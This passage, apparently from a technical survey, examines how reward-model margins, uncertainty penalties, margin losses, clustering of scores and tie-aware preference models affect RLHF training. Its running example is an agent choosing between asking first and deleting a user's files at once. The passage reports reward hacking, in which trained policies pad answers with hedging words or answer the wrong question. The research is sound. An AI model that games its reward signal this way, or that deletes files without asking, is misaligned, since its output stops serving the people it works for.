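The most common use of an uncertainty estimate is to lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that links the rules Coste and colleagues tested. They imagine an adversary who can choose a worse distribution of rewards but pays a KL cost for departing from the ensemble's distribution. The effective reward is then

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the ensemble. As β grows, this approaches the mean reward. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, although the two could differ.

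This penalty applies to the reward of each output, so the arbitrary constants matter again. The five margins from the disk-space example have a variance of 0.019. With β = 0.05, the penalty is ten times the variance. The table shows the effect of three ways of setting the constant in each model's scores.

| Constant chosen so that | Penalized score for asking | Penalized score for deleting | New margin |
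|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting always scores 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| The two scores sum to 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Asking always scores 0 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The models' preferences are the same in every row, but the penalty reverses the order in the first, has no effect in the second and widens the margin in the third. The penalty lowers the score of whichever behavior has the more variable reward, which could be asking first if the training data contain few examples of it. Penalizing uncertainty therefore doesn't automatically make an agent more cautious. A developer who wants uncertainty to count against deletion has to build that choice into the method.

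Pan and colleagues give uncertain samples less weight in GRPO instead of lowering their reward. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip and the policy writes four answers. A good answer scores 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. Reducing the weight of the long answer limits the damage if the reward model assigns it a wide range of rewards. This weighting would not help with two behaviors whose rewards are nearly equal and whose ranges are narrow.

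### Requesting labels or deferring to a person

New labels are most likely to help when the reward models disagree. One of Gleave and Irving's baselines chose the comparisons with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. It did no better than random selection, and they suggest it chose too many pairs on which people's answers inherently vary. When the models agree that a margin is small, a developer would learn more by asking how much the difference matters, as Whitfill and Slocum did.

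A system can also pass uncertain comparisons to a better judge. Xu and colleagues trained a model that takes two answers together and estimates their reward difference, along with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data. The model alone was 87.3% accurate on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate language model, raised accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%.

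The benefit was less consistent for safety. When the system sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the safety questions was 90.0% if it chose the pairs by uncertainty and 91.6% if it chose them at random. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, choosing by uncertainty gave higher accuracy on safety questions, 92.7% against 91.6%. These differences are small, but they give little reason to assume that a general uncertainty estimate will find the most serious mistakes.

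The replacement judge may be uncertain too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two common ways to check, which are to read the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible answers or to ask it the same question several times and see whether the verdict changes. Developers can use either signal to decide when to withhold a verdict and pass the case to a person. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, whose answers could then become training data.

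People can't review every flagged pair. On the earlier assumptions about summarization models, about 70% of random pairs would have margins below twice the noise, and most of those would be harmless choices between similar summaries. Human review is more practical for a short list of safety-critical choices. The reviewers should also read a sample of the unflagged pairs, because the ensemble may never flag an error that all its reward models share.

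## Training reward models for wider margins

An ensemble can show that two behaviors are nearly tied, but it doesn't widen the margin between them. To do that, a developer can change the reward model's training loss or the comparisons it learns from.

### The margin loss

The simplest change is to subtract a required margin, m₀, inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log logistic(r(A) − r(B) − m₀).

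Here the judge chose output A and rejected output B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a common extension of the standard loss, which has m₀ = 0.

If the current margin is m, each training step pushes the two scores apart with strength logistic(m₀ − m), which lies between 0 and 1.

| Current margin | Push, m₀ = 0 | Push, m₀ = 1 | Push, m₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
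| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The gradient with respect to the margin falls to one half in magnitude when the margin reaches m₀, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows. With m₀ = 3, a pair with a margin of 1 still gets a large gradient, while the ordinary loss would give it a small one.

When judges disagree about a pair, their votes push in opposite directions. If a share p of judges choose A, the two pushes balance when

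p · logistic(m₀ − m) = (1 − p) · logistic(m₀ + m).

For the disk-space agent, where 52.5% of judges want it to ask before deleting files, the solution is a margin of 0.10 with the ordinary loss, 0.19 with m₀ = 1, and 0.94 with m₀ = 3. A larger m₀ widens the margin, but the sign still depends only on which behavior the majority prefers, so a new sample of judges reverses the order exactly as often as before. If only 47.5% of a new sample want the agent to ask, for example, the margin with m₀ = 3 becomes −0.94.

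### Enlarging every reward

A reward model can also meet an absolute margin by making all its rewards larger. Suppose training multiplies every reward by ten. The disk-space margin rises from 0.10 to 1.0, which satisfies m₀ = 1, and the loss on the pair falls from 1.24 to 0.69. But the reward noise σ also rises from 0.15 to 1.5, so the ratio of margin to noise stays at 0.67, and about a quarter of retrained models still favor deleting at once.

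Enlarging the rewards raises the loss on any pair the model orders wrongly, but this does little to limit reward growth once a large network fits nearly all its training pairs.

Multiplying all the rewards by ten has no effect on best-of-n or on the advantages in GRPO. With a KL penalty, it is the same as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten, so the agent switches more abruptly between asking and deleting when the margin changes sign.

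Older margin methods avoid this problem by fixing the unit. A support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, measures the margin as the distance from each example to the decision boundary, so multiplying the classifier's output by ten doesn't change the margin. A developer could similarly set m₀ for a reward model as a multiple of the average spread of rewards within a prompt. Simply rescaling the rewards would then have no benefit, but the developer would still have to retrain with several seeds to find out whether the margin had grown relative to the noise.

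*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested a constant margin by adding m₀ = 1 to the DPO loss and training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with six seeds. The model ordered 71.2% of held-out pairs correctly, the same as without the margin. Another reward model scored its answers higher than those of the ordinary DPO model 54.9% of the time, so the margin did change the policy somewhat.

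### Margins from ratings of strength

A constant m₀ sets the same margin for a correction to dangerous medical advice as for a small improvement in style. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta instead based each pair's margin on how strongly annotators preferred one answer. Annotators picked the better of two answers and then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta used a large margin for the first rating and smaller ones for the others. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

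The margin term improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose answers were clearly different. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, as the scaling objection predicts. The final models stayed near chance on the closest pairs, as the table shows.

| Reward model, tested on its own kind of data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
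|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the final chat model. That is reasonable if a small rated difference means a small true gap Δ, but raters who can't see what was in the folder may rate asking first as only "slightly better" even when Δ is large.

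When raters do see the stakes, their ratings can keep a near-tie in votes from flipping, which a constant margin can't do. Suppose 52.5% of judges still choose asking first, but they rate it significantly better (m₀ = 3), while those who choose deletion rate it only slightly better (m₀ = 1). Training then settles at a margin of 1.4. If the next sample of judges splits 47.5 to 52.5, the margin is still 0.59, and asking first keeps the higher score until its share falls below about 43%. The ratings add information that the votes didn't contain, but they would work just as well for a minority that strongly favored deletion.

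Meta dropped the margin term a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". With enough comparisons, a network can probably infer much of a preference's strength from similar pairs, so the ratings add less. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses, and for some prompts it had annotators edit the chosen response into a third, better one. Lambert writes that most developers still reduce ratings to a simple choice between two outputs, without using the strength of the preference.

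A language model can supply the ratings too. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 sort pairs from HH-RLHF into four similar categories and used the categories to set the margin. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs GPT-4 had labeled. These gains are about as large as the differences Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models that varied only in their seeds.

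### Margins that adapt during training

Ratings cost money, so several methods take the margin from reward models instead. Wang and colleagues used ten reward models to grade the preferences in HH-RLHF and set each pair's m₀ to its average margin across the ten. Adding m₀ to the loss improved accuracy when they trained on the whole dataset. It helped only slightly when they trained on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, because those pairs already had wide margins. Combining m₀ with softened labels worked much better on that tenth.

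This rule barely changes the push on a near-tie. If the ten models give the disk-space pair an average margin of 0.10, then m₀ = 0.10, and the push at that margin rises only from 0.48 to 0.50. The rule does reduce the damage from probable labeling mistakes. The study-advice pair had an average margin of −5.86, so its m₀ is also −5.86. When the model scores the answer labeled better that far below the other, the push toward the doubtful label is half as strong as with the ordinary loss.

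With the margin alone, the reward model's accuracy on the original test data peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, and its accuracy on test data relabeled by GPT-4 fluctuated widely. When Wang and colleagues used this reward model for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the policy moved away from its starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, as it did with the ordinary reward model.

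Qin and colleagues tried a rule that concentrates on narrow margins. They calculated the average margin in each batch of training pairs and used it as m₀ for pairs below the average. Pairs above it kept the ordinary loss. If the batch average is 1, the push on the disk-space pair rises from 0.48 to 0.71. Enlarging all the rewards doesn't help satisfy this rule, because the average grows as well. If every reward becomes ten times as large, the pair falls 9 below the average instead of 0.9, and its loss rises from 1.2 to 9.0.

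The batch rule raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 58.9% to 65.2% for a model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion. The larger model gained less than one point on each of six datasets. The rule also pushes the margin of every narrow pair toward the average, whether the pair is two ways of freeing disk space or two equally clear summaries. This could make the reward model more oversensitive.

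A margin that is adequate on the training pairs may shrink on the outputs of a trained policy. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model distinguished less and less between a policy's answers as training changed them. Their remedy, MetaRM, has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's weights to increase the differences between those answers' scores.
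3. Calculate the ordinary loss on the original comparisons with the adjusted weights.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original weights.

Repeating this as the policy changed improved the language model for three to four rounds. But nobody judges the new answers, so the second step spreads the scores apart without any information about which answer should score higher.

### Asking which preference is stronger

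Chittepu and colleagues obtain margins by asking a labeler to compare two preferences. For example, is the preference for asking before deleting stronger than the preference for one summary over another? The labeler doesn't have to put a number on either. If the first is stronger, the current margin of the second becomes its m₀:

loss = −log logistic(stronger margin − weaker margin).

During this step, training treats the weaker margin as a fixed number. Otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make that margin negative. The researchers also limited the weaker margin to a set range and calculated it with a slowly changing copy of the policy, because the loss was unstable without these precautions.

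They tested the method with DPO, so the margins are differences in the policy's implicit rewards. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, where language models had already scored the answers, and they used the score differences to decide which preference was stronger. They paired preferences in two ways. Random sampling drew both preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. Iterative sampling paired every preference with the same number of weaker ones.

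| Method | Held-out accuracy | Correlation with score differences | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 50% by definition |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

Iterative sampling improved accuracy on weak preferences but lowered it on strong ones, and its answers were worse than those from random sampling. Its accuracy may have little to do with the labels, because accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced them with random ones. This suggests that the model simply benefited from seeing more of the weak preferences.

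In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences directly. It agreed with the order of the score differences 75.4% of the time, and the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO on 62.2% of prompts. With labels based on the dataset's scores, random sampling raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 71.5% to 81.9%, but with GPT-4.1's labels it fell from 64.1% to 62.5%.

For safety-critical choices, the most useful part of this method may be asking labelers how strong their preferences are. A labeler who knows what was in the folder can mark the disk-space preference as stronger than hundreds of stylistic ones, which they couldn't do by only voting for one of the two behaviors.

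### Strength from agreement and response time

Annotators tend to decide faster and agree with each other more often when one option is clearly better, so response times and agreement rates can hint at how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest preference. It ranks them within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, so that a fast worker's quick answers don't all look like strong preferences.

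The reward model then learns margins that reproduce the ranking. For two comparisons with margins m₁ and m₂, where the first is stronger, the probability of the right order is

e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂ + 1) × e^m₂ / (e^m₂ + 1).

This is the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. The 1 stands for an imaginary item with a margin of zero, which always belongs last and so keeps the real margins positive. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. Margins of 1.7 and 0.5 give a probability of 42%, while two margins of 1.1 give 32%, so training favors unequal margins even when their total is the same. Doubling the margins of 1.7 and 0.5 raises the probability to 65%, so this loss also favors larger rewards.

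In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers also tested real judgments from MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, and trained with 30 seeds. Ranking comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Ranking them by how strong the annotators said their preferences were raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings.

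Agreement among judges was the best signal here, but it is the wrong one for the disk-space agent. A pair on which judges split 52.5 to 47.5 ranks last, and training then keeps its margin smaller than those of other pairs.

### Wider margins from the comparisons themselves

Developers can also widen margins by changing which outputs the judges compare. One common method applies best-of-n to training data: draw N outputs from a base model, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what Bradley-Terry training learns from these pairs.

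Let F(y) be the share of the base model's outputs that are no better than y. If the rejected output comes from a separate draw, the learned margin between A and B is

m = N · log[F(A)/F(B)] + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

Suppose B is better than 50% of the base model's outputs and A is better than 60%. Each additional candidate then adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to the margin. If A is better than 90% of the outputs, each candidate adds 0.59. The margin widens faster when more of the base model's outputs rank between A and B. The formula is only approximate when the rejected output comes from the same N candidates, as it usually does, but it becomes more accurate as N grows.

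Developers can influence what falls in between by choosing or filtering the base model. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues recommend outputs that are flawed but not obviously dangerous. In the disk-space case, for example, the agent might list the files and then delete them without waiting for an answer.

They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harmlessness judgments, using N = 4 and ten seeds. Accuracy improved most when they made responses around the 15th percentile of quality more common, and fell substantially when they did the same around the 85th.

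When N is large, the chosen outputs all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling outputs and the reward model learns less about how those compare. On synthetic data, a large N was best when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. Using N = 16 took a quarter as many comparisons but twice as many generated outputs, so it makes sense when human judgments are the main expense.

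Unlike multiplying every reward by ten, this method can improve the order of close pairs, because it widens the margins without increasing the estimation error to match. This holds as long as the loss of middling comparisons doesn't outweigh the benefit. The theory assumes that the judge always recognizes the better output. It fits cases where the preference is reliable but the data are few, and it offers much less when judges really are split. The margin also depends on how many outputs lie between A and B, so a base model that produces many slightly different summaries will also widen the margins between summaries.

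### Removing close pairs or keeping them

Many developers drop comparisons between outputs with similar ratings because they assume these are mostly noise. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) varied how far apart two answers' ratings had to be for the pair to be used in training. The method repeatedly samples answers from a policy, has GPT-4o rate them from 0 to 6, and trains on the pairs that qualify. The win rates below are against GPT-4o's own answers, adjusted for length. The starting model's win rate was 31.7%.

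| Minimum rating difference | Pairs | Average rating of rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The strictest threshold kept about one in 82 pairs and did no measurable harm. Each row is a single training run, so the differences of up to 2.4 points may be noise. The experiment has no run without a threshold, and the thresholds also changed how many updates each policy received and what share of the preferred answers came from GPT-4o.

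A test of general chat quality wouldn't reveal whether filtering had removed the few comparisons that teach an agent to ask first. If GPT-4o rates asking first a 5 and deleting immediately a 4, any margin threshold above 1 removes the pair. The policy then has to learn to ask first from other examples, such as pairs in which the rejected answer was terrible.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that training on close pairs works poorly under the usual loss. They trained policies with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of rating difference, and the policies got worse as the differences narrowed. One explanation is that when two answers are nearly identical, DPO can lower the probability of both.

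The MixDPO method first trains with DPO on the pairs that differ clearly, from easiest to hardest. It then does supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 close pairs, training the model to reproduce the chosen answer and ignoring the rejected one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.4% with MixDPO, up from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the model did worse with MixDPO than with ordinary DPO. The benefit also depended on treating few pairs as close. Raising the cutoff from a rating difference of 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO.

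These results show that close pairs can contain good answers, but they are weak evidence about margins, because supervised fine-tuning never compares the two outputs. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers could even do harm where judges are split. If 47.5% of the labels on disk-space pairs favor deletion, nearly half of the chosen answers will show the agent deleting files without asking. Pang and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both judged general answer quality, so neither study shows whether close pairs about serious choices belong in the data.

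### When strong preferences disturb close ones

Most of these methods widen the margins of preferences that are already strong, which can make predictions for other preferences less stable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that in both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, a small change in one preference's probability can greatly change the prediction for another, especially when some preferences are dominant, with probabilities near 0 or 1.

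The reason is that margins add up. Let C be a third behavior, wiping the whole disk. The margin of asking first (A) over deleting the files at once (B) equals A's margin over C minus B's margin over C. Suppose 99.1% of judges prefer A to C and 99.0% prefer B to C. The two margins are 4.70 and 4.60, so the model predicts that 53% of judges prefer A to B. If the share preferring A to C drops by one percentage point, to 98.1%, A's margin over C falls to 3.94, and the model predicts that 34% prefer A to B.

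The effect is much smaller when preferences are moderate. If 52.6% prefer A to C and 50% prefer B to C, a one-point drop in the first share also lowers the predicted share preferring A to B by about one point.

Strong preferences are also harder to measure on the log-odds scale. With 100 judgments of one pair, the standard error of the margin is 0.2 when judges are evenly split but 1.0 when 99% of them agree. If the margin between two closely matched responses, A and B, were estimated from 100 judgments of each against C, with 99% agreement in both sets, its standard error would be about 1.4, seven times that of 100 direct comparisons of A with B. The direction of each strong preference would still be clear, since a margin of 4.6 is several times its standard error, but the order of A and B would be uncertain because it depends on the small difference between the two margins.

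Direct comparisons of A and B limit this effect, which is another reason to keep close pairs about serious choices in the training data. A developer who adds a margin term for strong preferences should retrain with several seeds, with and without the term, and compare the ratio of margin to noise on the close safety pairs. Accuracy on the strong pairs may improve while the ranking between asking first and deleting at once becomes less stable.

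## Treating small reward gaps as ties

A wider margin is useful only when one behavior is better. If two summaries are equally clear, the ideal margin is zero, and any gap in their scores pushes the policy toward one of them for no good reason. Developers can therefore ignore small gaps instead of widening them.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating small reward gaps as ties by rounding a reward model's scores into a few levels, to reduce oversensitivity.

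### Discriminative ability and specificity

They assume that the true quality of an output comes in whole-number levels, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. They then measure two things, and a reward gap no larger than a tolerance ε counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the chance that r(A) > r(B) + ε when A is better than B.
- Specificity is the chance that r(A) and r(B) differ by at most ε when A and B are equally good. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

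Most accuracy tests contain no equally good pairs, so they measure only discriminative ability with ε = 0.

One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table shows how the reward model Skywork V1 scored seven of the answers.

| Answer | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
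| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Cabal and Farah both won the men's doubles, but their scores differ by 3.9, and Farah scores below Sock, who didn't win. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

A larger tolerance wouldn't solve the problem. Treating Djokovic and Farah as tied would take a tolerance of 18, but Djokovic is only 17.5 above Sock, so that tolerance would also tie a correct answer with a wrong one.

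### Why a perfect ranking can be oversensitive

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have a specificity of zero. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a simple model of the reward:

reward = s × quality level + constant + error,

where s is the reward for one extra level of quality and every error is smaller than s/2. With s = 1 and a constant of zero, wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and correct ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, but two correct answers can differ by almost 1 and will practically never have the same score.

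If the errors are uniformly distributed and ε is in units of s, then for neighboring levels

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)².

A tolerance of 0.1 gives 99.5% and 19%. The average of the two measures peaks at 83%, when the tolerance is two-thirds. When there are only two levels of quality, a single cutoff halfway between them does better. Answers above 0.5 get a reward of 1, those below get 0, and both measures reach 100%.

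This result requires three strong assumptions: people can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels, each level adds the same amount of reward, and every error is smaller than half a level. The third assumption rules out near-ties in which noise reverses the order.

Viswanathan and colleagues also analyze normally distributed errors, which can be of any size. A cutoff halfway between the levels still improves the average of specificity and discriminative ability, but it can greatly reduce discriminative ability. If the standard deviation of the errors equals the gap between levels, the cutoff raises specificity from 0% to 57% and lowers discriminative ability from 76% to 48%. Weighting the two equally is reasonable for trivia questions, but for an agent that may delete someone's files, failing to tell a good action from a bad one is much worse than preferring one of two good ones.

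### Clustering the scores

Developers don't know where the true levels lie, so the algorithm estimates them from each group of outputs:

1. Score every output several times, each time randomly switching off a small share of the reward model's network. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of an output's scores serves as an estimate of their uncertainty.
2. For every pair of outputs, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ. The calculation treats the two rewards as independent and normally distributed.
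3. Group the outputs so that this probability exceeds a second threshold, p*, for every pair within a cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the ranks as the new rewards.

The researchers used four passes and switched off 2% of the network in each. They chose Δ and p* using 13 handwritten prompts, which gave Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8 for Skywork V1. The algorithm works without retraining the reward model, and it made GRPO runs about 15% longer.

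Suppose two outputs score 4 apart, each with an uncertainty of 3. The probability that their rewards differ by less than 10 is 92%, so they can share a cluster. At 8 apart, the probability drops to 68%, and they end up in different clusters. Behavior can therefore still switch abruptly at the boundary between clusters, where a small change in score turns a tie into a gap of one full level.

High uncertainty also prevents merging, because the algorithm merges two scores only when they are likely enough to be close. If each uncertainty rises to 6, even two outputs with identical scores have a 76% chance of differing by less than 10, which is too low for the algorithm to merge them. It may therefore leave a near-tie caused by a very noisy reward unmerged and widen an unreliable gap to a full level. Dropout also measures the uncertainty of one trained reward model, which can differ from the noise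 between retrained models.

### Results on questions with several correct answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the Ties questions from RewardBench 2, setting the tolerance at 10% of each prompt's score spread. Each table cell gives the result before and after clustering. The last column is the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored above every wrong one.

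| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Clustering raised the average of the first two measures for every model. But it often merged correct answers with wrong ones, as the last column shows. At least one correct answer lost its lead this way on about a quarter of the prompts for Skywork V1 and nearly half for GRM. Such merging could be more common where right and wrong are less clear.

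The size of the benefit for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. A second test, which varied the number of dropout passes, gives a specificity of 43.6% at the default setting, much closer to the original 42.4% than to 52.5%.

Simpler methods did worse on the average of the two measures. Splitting each group of scores at the median raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%. Averaging the four dropout scores brought no improvement.

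### Results in reinforcement learning

To test whether clustering reduces reward hacking, the researchers built preference data with a weak preference for hedging. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions correctly. The remaining pairs contained two equally correct answers and favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these data and then policies on the rewards, with three runs per setup.

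When 20% of the pairs favored hedging, the policy trained on the original rewards first improved at the task, then got worse as it hedged more. It ended up adding "possibly" throughout its answer to one riddle. The policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and stayed good at the task. When 10% of the pairs favored hedging, the original rewards did less damage. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

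The experiment shows that clustering can suppress a weak preference that competes with a strong one. But the algorithm had no information that hedging was unwanted. If the same minority of pairs had taught an agent to ask before deleting files, clustering could have suppressed that too.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them math and instruction-following tasks and half real user requests. They used four existing reward models, two KL penalties and three seeds, and tested the policies on two math benchmarks and one for instruction following. Clustering was significantly better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. The table shows average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before this training.

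| Reward model | β = 0.01, original | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, original | β = 0.05, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped a lot where training on the original rewards had gone badly and made little difference elsewhere. The 18-point drop for Skywork V2 came from one run in which the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The drop counts as insignificant only because the three runs varied so much. "Significant" here means a difference of more than one standard deviation, which is a lenient standard with three seeds, but chance alone should have produced about as many losses as gains.

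All the reinforcement learning used one base model and one algorithm, and none of the benchmarks tested safety-critical choices.

### Letting judges declare a tie

Clustering infers ties from the scores. A developer can also get them from the judges, by letting them answer that neither output is better. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for this answer. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended it by assuming that judges can't perceive differences below a threshold, α:

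P(A preferred) = logistic(m − α), P(B preferred) = logistic(−m − α), and a tie has the remaining probability.

With α = 1.1, equally good outputs tie half the time. At a margin of 0.10, the model predicts that 27% of judges choose A, 23% choose B and 50% declare a tie. At a margin of 3, it predicts that 87% choose A and 11% declare a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. This keeps the odds of A over B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

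Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use both models in DPO. When a judge clearly prefers A, the Rao-Kupper loss equals the margin loss with m₀ = α. The loss for ties is new, and it pulls the margin toward zero from either side.

The experiments covered translation and summarization. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data made the policies worse. The tie-aware versions of DPO did as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and their policies stayed closer to the reference policy.

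The table gives the average reward margins on held-out Chinese-to-English translations, with standard deviations in brackets. The DPO penalty was β = 0.1.

| Method | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Ordinary DPO, with tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper, with tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson, with tied pairs | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

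Without tied pairs in its training data, ordinary DPO strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, and which one varied from pair to pair. The Rao-Kupper version cut the spread of margins on tied pairs to a tenth, but cut the average margin on clear pairs only to about a third. It correctly classified more of the tied pairs (71.7%, up from 33.1%) but fewer of the clear pairs (74.5%, down from 87.1%).

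The source of the tie labels matters. For summarization, Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model and, for each prompt, labeled the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. For the disk-space agent, this procedure could label asking first and deleting at once as a tie because their margin is only 0.10, and then train the policy to keep that margin near zero.

A judge who declares a tie provides better evidence of one than a small reward gap does, but only about what the judge could see. Judges who split evenly may have strong preferences on both sides, so an even split is not the same as a tie.

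### What decides between tied behaviors

With a KL penalty, behaviors with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, which is why Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. If the reference policy favors a careless behavior over a careful one with the same reward, the trained policy will too.

A developer can instead add a deliberate tie-breaker to the reward. For example, a small bonus can favor a required format among equally correct answers, and a small penalty can favor shorter reasoning.

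Length control is a practical example. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems in a requested number of tokens. The reward was

1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

A correct answer that misses its target by 100 tokens earns 0.97, and one that misses by 1,000 earns 0.70. After 700 training steps, the model's average deviation was about 3% on math tests, though it was 20% to 40% on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of a comparable model trained without length targets. A difference of 0.0003 per token was therefore enough to control behavior closely at little cost to the main goal. (The researchers used GRPO, whose group normalization can magnify a tie-breaker.)

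The penalty can do more than break ties. It cancels the whole reward for a correct answer that is 3,333 tokens from the target. Training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so a correct 4,000-token answer to a request for 100 tokens would earn −0.17, less than a wrong answer of the right length.

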